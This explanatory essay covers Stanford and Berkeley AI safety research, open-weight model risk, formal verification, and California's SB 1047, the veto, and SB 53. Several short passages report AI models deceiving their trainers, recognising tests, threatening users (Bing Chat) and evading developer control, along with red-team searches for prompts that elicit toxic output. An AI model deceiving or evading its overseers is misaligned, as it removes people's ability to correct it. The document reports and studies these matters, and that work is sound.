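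Marin, which Liang's group launched in 2025, discloses much more than the index covers. Researchers propose each experiment in public, and anyone can comment on the code and watch the results, including those of failed runs. Outsiders can search the training data for test questions or repeat a suspicious experiment. But Marin's models are much smaller than the leading companies' models, and even a complete record of training doesn't explain why a network gives a particular answer.

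Landay thinks that judging a system's safety requires knowing what is in it. For example, a model that saw a test's answers in training may do well on the test but badly in use. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model could also have learned CyberGym's answers in training, because the fixes for the software flaws in the test are public.

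Still, Landay puts it too strongly. Outsiders can show that a closed system is harmful by getting it to do something harmful, just as doctors can discover a drug's side effects without knowing its formula. Outsiders need to know what is inside mainly to show that a system is safe, because no set of tests can cover everything it might do.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses other people's data, found that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on capability tests, but few publish results on safety or fairness tests. AI News reported that, of the models compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two such tests. Several leading models got good safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. This supports Song's case for testing with attackers in mind.

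The AI Index also counted 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI warns that this count relies heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. The rise could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use of AI or more press coverage. Gaps in safety reporting are also hard to interpret, because a company may run a test without publishing the result.

### The dispute over open-weight models

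Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, limits what a company can do about dangerous faults. If it finds one in a model on its own servers, it can repair the model, block a user or shut the service down. It can't do this for copies that people have downloaded, and users can retrain those copies to remove safeguards.

CRFM researchers replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Liang and Song co-wrote with Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others. They argued that critics should count only the marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. If a library book contains the same dangerous instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They recommended starting with a specific threat, looking at existing defenses, and then assessing how much worse an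 open model would make the threat. They found that there wasn't enough evidence to make that assessment for most kinds of misuse.

This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If each of ten new models increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10% over the one before, together they multiply that number by about 2.6. A reassuring study of one generation of models also may not apply to the next. The best CyberGym score, for example, rose from 22% to more than 80% in about a year. A developer who underestimates the risk can't recall the weights after releasing them.

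Landay's case for openness doesn't settle this dispute, because a company can release a model's weights without explaining how it produced them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer open-weight models, yet they averaged only 30 points on the 2025 Transparency Index. A company could also publish a detailed account of its data and tests while keeping the weights private. Outsiders would then have much of the information Landay wants them to have, and the company could still withdraw the model.

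### Proof and stress testing at Stanford

The Stanford Center for AI Safety uses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for all inputs in a given range. Tests can't prove this, because they cover only the inputs somebody tries. Suppose a simple network takes a number *x* between 0 and 3, subtracts 1, changes any negative result to 0 and then doubles the result. Engineers want to know that the output never exceeds 5. If *x* is 1 or less, the output is 0. If *x* is more than 1, the output is 2(*x* - 1), which is at most 4. These two cases cover every input between 0 and 3, so the output never exceeds 5 in that range.

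Real networks have many more cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer studied a prototype system to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. The system had 45 small networks, which took in the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and advised the drone to turn or carry on. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, like the one in the simple example, so there were up to 2^300 combinations. Their program avoided checking most of these by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

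One requirement was that a network should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances. The researchers proved that most of the networks met this requirement. For another requirement, they found an input that made a network give the wrong advice. Verification can produce a proof or an example of failure, but sometimes the program runs out of time and produces neither.

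A proof about the network doesn't cover a broken sensor or a gust of wind. Kochenderfer's group uses adaptive stress testing for these. Engineers build a simulator, define a failure such as a near collision, and estimate how likely different events are. A learning program then searches for the most likely chain of events that ends in failure. It might find that two small sensor errors and a late turn are enough. Engineers can fix the failures it finds, but they can't conclude that there are no others.

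Both methods suit machines with a well-defined job, and they reflect an engineer's view of risk, in which harm comes from a component that doesn't do what its designers specified. Language models are much harder to check, because they are vastly larger than the collision-avoidance networks and nobody knows how to write "never deceives the user" as a mathematical property. Russell's King Midas problem also applies, because a proof guarantees only the requirement that people wrote down, which may not be what they wanted.

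Stress testing carries over to language models more easily. In 2024, Kochenderfer and three colleagues trained a program to search for prompts that an ordinary person might write and that would make a model produce toxic text. This kind of search can find realistic failures that artificial prompts would miss. However, it needs another program to detect the failures, and subtle lies are harder to detect than insults.

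The center now has a research area for foundation models alongside its work on vehicles and aircraft. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* lists Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao, who works on navigation, as co-directors. The program for that October meeting included one talk on stress testing to make language models "less deceptive" and another on attacks that involve several agents. Some of the center's money comes from companies with a direct interest in the results. According to the center's *Executive Overview* (2026), the highest level of membership costs $300,000 a year and lets a company help define research projects, but the center promises to publish all results that members pay for.

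## What the leaders did about California's AI laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made the largest AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks. Russell campaigned for the bill and Li against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked Li and two other scholars for advice. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53.

### SB 1047

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated would need about 12 days at its theoretical top speed to do that many calculations. The bill also covered retraining such a model on a very large scale, if the retraining cost more than $10 million.

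State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

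Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish it with any secrets removed, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and couldn't have released it if the risk was "unreasonable". The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and couldn't have punished employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For any model above the cost threshold, the 10% limit would have been at least $10 million.

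Russell supported the bill in a letter to Newsom and legislative leaders on August 7, 2024, signed with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". Companies would assess their own risks, wouldn't need permission to train or release a model, and wouldn't be automatically liable for a catastrophe. This was much less than the government certification Russell wants. The four still supported the bill because they thought some catastrophic risks could appear within years and companies had strong incentives to break voluntary promises. They didn't expect startups to leave the state, since few could afford a $100 million model and the bill applied to anyone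 doing business in California.

### Li's objections

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, published in Fortune the day before, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt open-source developers, universities and small companies without addressing harms such as bias and deepfakes. Legislators amended the bill on August 19 and 22, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, so the final text differs somewhat from the one she criticized. One of the amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to a press release quoted in *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, an online discussion among supporters.

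Li claimed that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would fear that a model they had built on might be deleted. The final bill doesn't support this. It required a developer to be able to stop only its own training and the copies it controlled, so a student who had downloaded a model would have kept it. Companies that rented out large computing clusters did have to be able to cut off a customer's models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

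Li had a better reason to worry about open models, although she didn't put it this way. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models wouldn't cause critical harm, and it counted removing a model's safeguards as an alteration. That is hard to do with a model that anyone can download. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the burden on open-source companies would still be significant after changes meant to reduce it. A cautious company might have kept its largest models closed, and universities that study such models would then have lost access to them.

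She also wrote that if somebody misused a model, the original developer would be liable as well as that person, which overstates developers' liability under the final bill. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere wouldn't have counted. This exception resembles the marginal-risk test that Liang and Song had proposed for open models. The "budding coders" Li wanted to protect would have had no duties under the bill unless they spent many millions of dollars on training.

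Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold, but said they could exceed it if public investment grew. To exceed it, a university would have to spend more than $100 million training one model. The bill also required the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. This was a step toward the public investment she wanted, although it depended on funding from the legislature.

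Li was right that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but the state could still deal with those problems separately, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that September. She was also right that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary, because a model trained with just under 10^26 calculations is hardly safer than one trained with just over that number.

In *Fortune* on August 15, Bengio defended the bill as a reasonable step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through Li's claims one by one in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, and told her that she had misread the bill and offered too little as an alternative.

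Critics also objected to her business interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of three firms that led a $230 million investment in World Labs, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Its partner Martin Casado was a leading opponent of SB 1047. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) quotes him as saying he had been "actually driving the conversation". The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's article had mentioned her link to the firm. He also called her kill-switch claim false in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Li doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Readers should have known about the investment, but it doesn't make her arguments wrong. Comparing them with the text of the bill is a better way to find out which were wrong.

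### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill judged models by their cost and size, when a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that it put strict rules on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Li complained that the bill might cover too many developers, including universities and small companies, whereas Newsom's point about small models suggests that it covered too few models.

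He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and asked researchers for help. Fortune pointed out that he chose one of the bill's most vocal opponents to lead them.

### How much evidence a law needs

Five days before the veto, Li, Liang and Song had joined 14 other researchers in calling for a position between strong regulation and none, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that any "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses, but took no side on SB 1047. They wanted more research on marginal risk, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real harm. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible events with responses. With this, people who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice make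 a biological weapon could agree now on what to do if one does.

Song complained that December of a "madness about AI regulation". By her count, American lawmakers had considered 120 federal proposals in a year and 600 more in 45 states, and she thought many were rushed. She was troubled by how SB 1047 had divided AI researchers. She had joined Russell, Darrell and Abbeel in signing the 2024 warning in Science about losing control of AI, but taking that danger seriously didn't commit her to Russell's views on legislation.

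Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former collaborator of Russell's who had helped develop the assistance game, co-wrote one of the main replies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguished rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they must do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind, such as a ban on releasing some kinds of model. But it is a reason to pass the second kind quickly, such as a duty to record risks and report accidents, because companies hold much of the missing information. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

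Casper and colleagues also warned that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. They pointed out that tobacco and oil companies had tried to delay regulation by calling for more research.

Their distinction is useful for judging SB 1047, which contained both kinds of rule. Most of the bill concerned plans, tests, audits and reports, and a shortage of evidence was a poor reason to reject those. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a heavier commitment, and the researchers' demand for strong evidence was more persuasive there. The two groups disagreed less than they seemed to, since Li, Liang and Song had also asked for more transparency, although they wanted further study of which companies should disclose what.

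Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the proposal's 17 signatories, including Li and Liang, hadn't listed their ties to AI companies there. The proposal later included a general note about unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the companies.

Science published a revised version in July 2025, and this time the authors named the companies they had ties to. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing, and said that policymakers shouldn't "remain idle" while evidence was incomplete. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterward, require companies to disclose more about safety and protect outside researchers from legal action. Casper and colleagues had wanted most of these measures too.

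### The California report

Three of the authors added in 2025 had worked on the advice Newsom had asked for, which was published on June 17, 2025, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Liang and Song were senior advisors, and Jessica Newman of CLTC and Bengio were among the reviewers of a draft.

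The report doesn't support or oppose any bill. Its principles are more specific than the 2024 proposal:

- **Transparency:** Companies should publish information about how they acquire data, how they keep models safe and secure, what tests they run before release, and what effects their models have.
- **Outside evaluation:** Independent researchers should have a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection when they test a model in good faith. Many companies' terms of use forbid people to get around a model's safeguards, which is exactly what a researcher studying misuse has to do.
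- **Whistleblowers:** The law should clearly protect employees who reveal dangers.
- **Incident reporting:** The state should collect reports of harm after release, because even perfectly designed rules won't prevent every accident. Existing regulators might be able to deal with many of the problems that come to light.
- **Thresholds:** Lawmakers need some way to decide which developers a rule covers, and could use training computation or the number of users. They should be able to change both the number and the measure.

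Li and her co-leads moved far from the idea that lawmakers should wait for proof of risks that nobody has yet observed. They argued that models, simulations and historical comparisons count as evidence. For example, people didn't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. They also argued that outsiders need to be able to check what companies know, because oil companies had predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago while stressing the uncertainty in public. They concluded that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, the cost of doing nothing now would be "extremely high".

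The report doesn't say how likely they are to be right. It lists loss of control, biological attacks and AI hacking among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing. Some of that evidence was recent. In May 2025, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. Researchers had also seen models deceive the people training them and recognize when they were being tested. Russell and his co-signers had predicted that, within a year, newer models would make rejecting SB 1047 look worse. Ten months later, the report, led by one of the bill's main opponents, described stronger evidence for the dangers that worried them, although it didn't say the veto was a mistake.

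Li had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring bias and deepfakes, yet the report, like the bill, focuses on frontier models, the most capable foundation models. It lists bias and sexual images made without consent among AI's established harms, but the measures it proposes for them are mostly general, such as incident reporting. Jobs and the environmental effects of data centers are outside its scope.

### SB 53

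Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, and its opening findings credit the group that Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Thresholds that lawmakers can revise | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
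| Safety plan | Required before training; edited version public | Publish safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Independent evaluation, with a safe harbor | No audit or safe harbor; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in risk assessments |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
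| Whistleblowers | Protected | Clear protection | Protected, but chiefly staff who work on safety risks |
| Shutdown | Required | Not among its principles | Not required |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | Not among its principles | No general ban on release |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | No amount proposed | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 follows the report most closely on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. It adopts much less of the report's advice on outside evaluation, which matters because a company's published plan is hard to check without independent access to its models. The law keeps CalCompute and the 10^26 threshold that researchers had criticized, but the state's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027.

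The law dropped the parts of SB 1047 that Li had attacked most strongly, including the shutdown requirement and the broad duty of care over altered copies. A developer of open-weight models now has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk but doesn't have to guarantee that it can shut them down. The maximum penalty per violation is also small for the companies concerned, at 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

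SB 53 still covers Russell's main worry, that a model could end up "evading the control" of its developer or user. The law counts this as a possible source of catastrophe if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must plan for this danger and report certain incidents involving it, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

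The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Until then, people outside the government can read companies' plans but have no official count of incidents.

Russell has since supported a different approach. He, Bengio, Hinton and Lessig signed *Open Letter the Merits of SB 813*, in support of a California bill that proposed giving independent expert bodies a role in certifying AI systems. The letter called the bill the best-designed model so far and praised its "evidence-based framework". Certification by outside experts is closer than SB 1047 or SB 53 to how governments approve airliners, the comparison Russell prefers.
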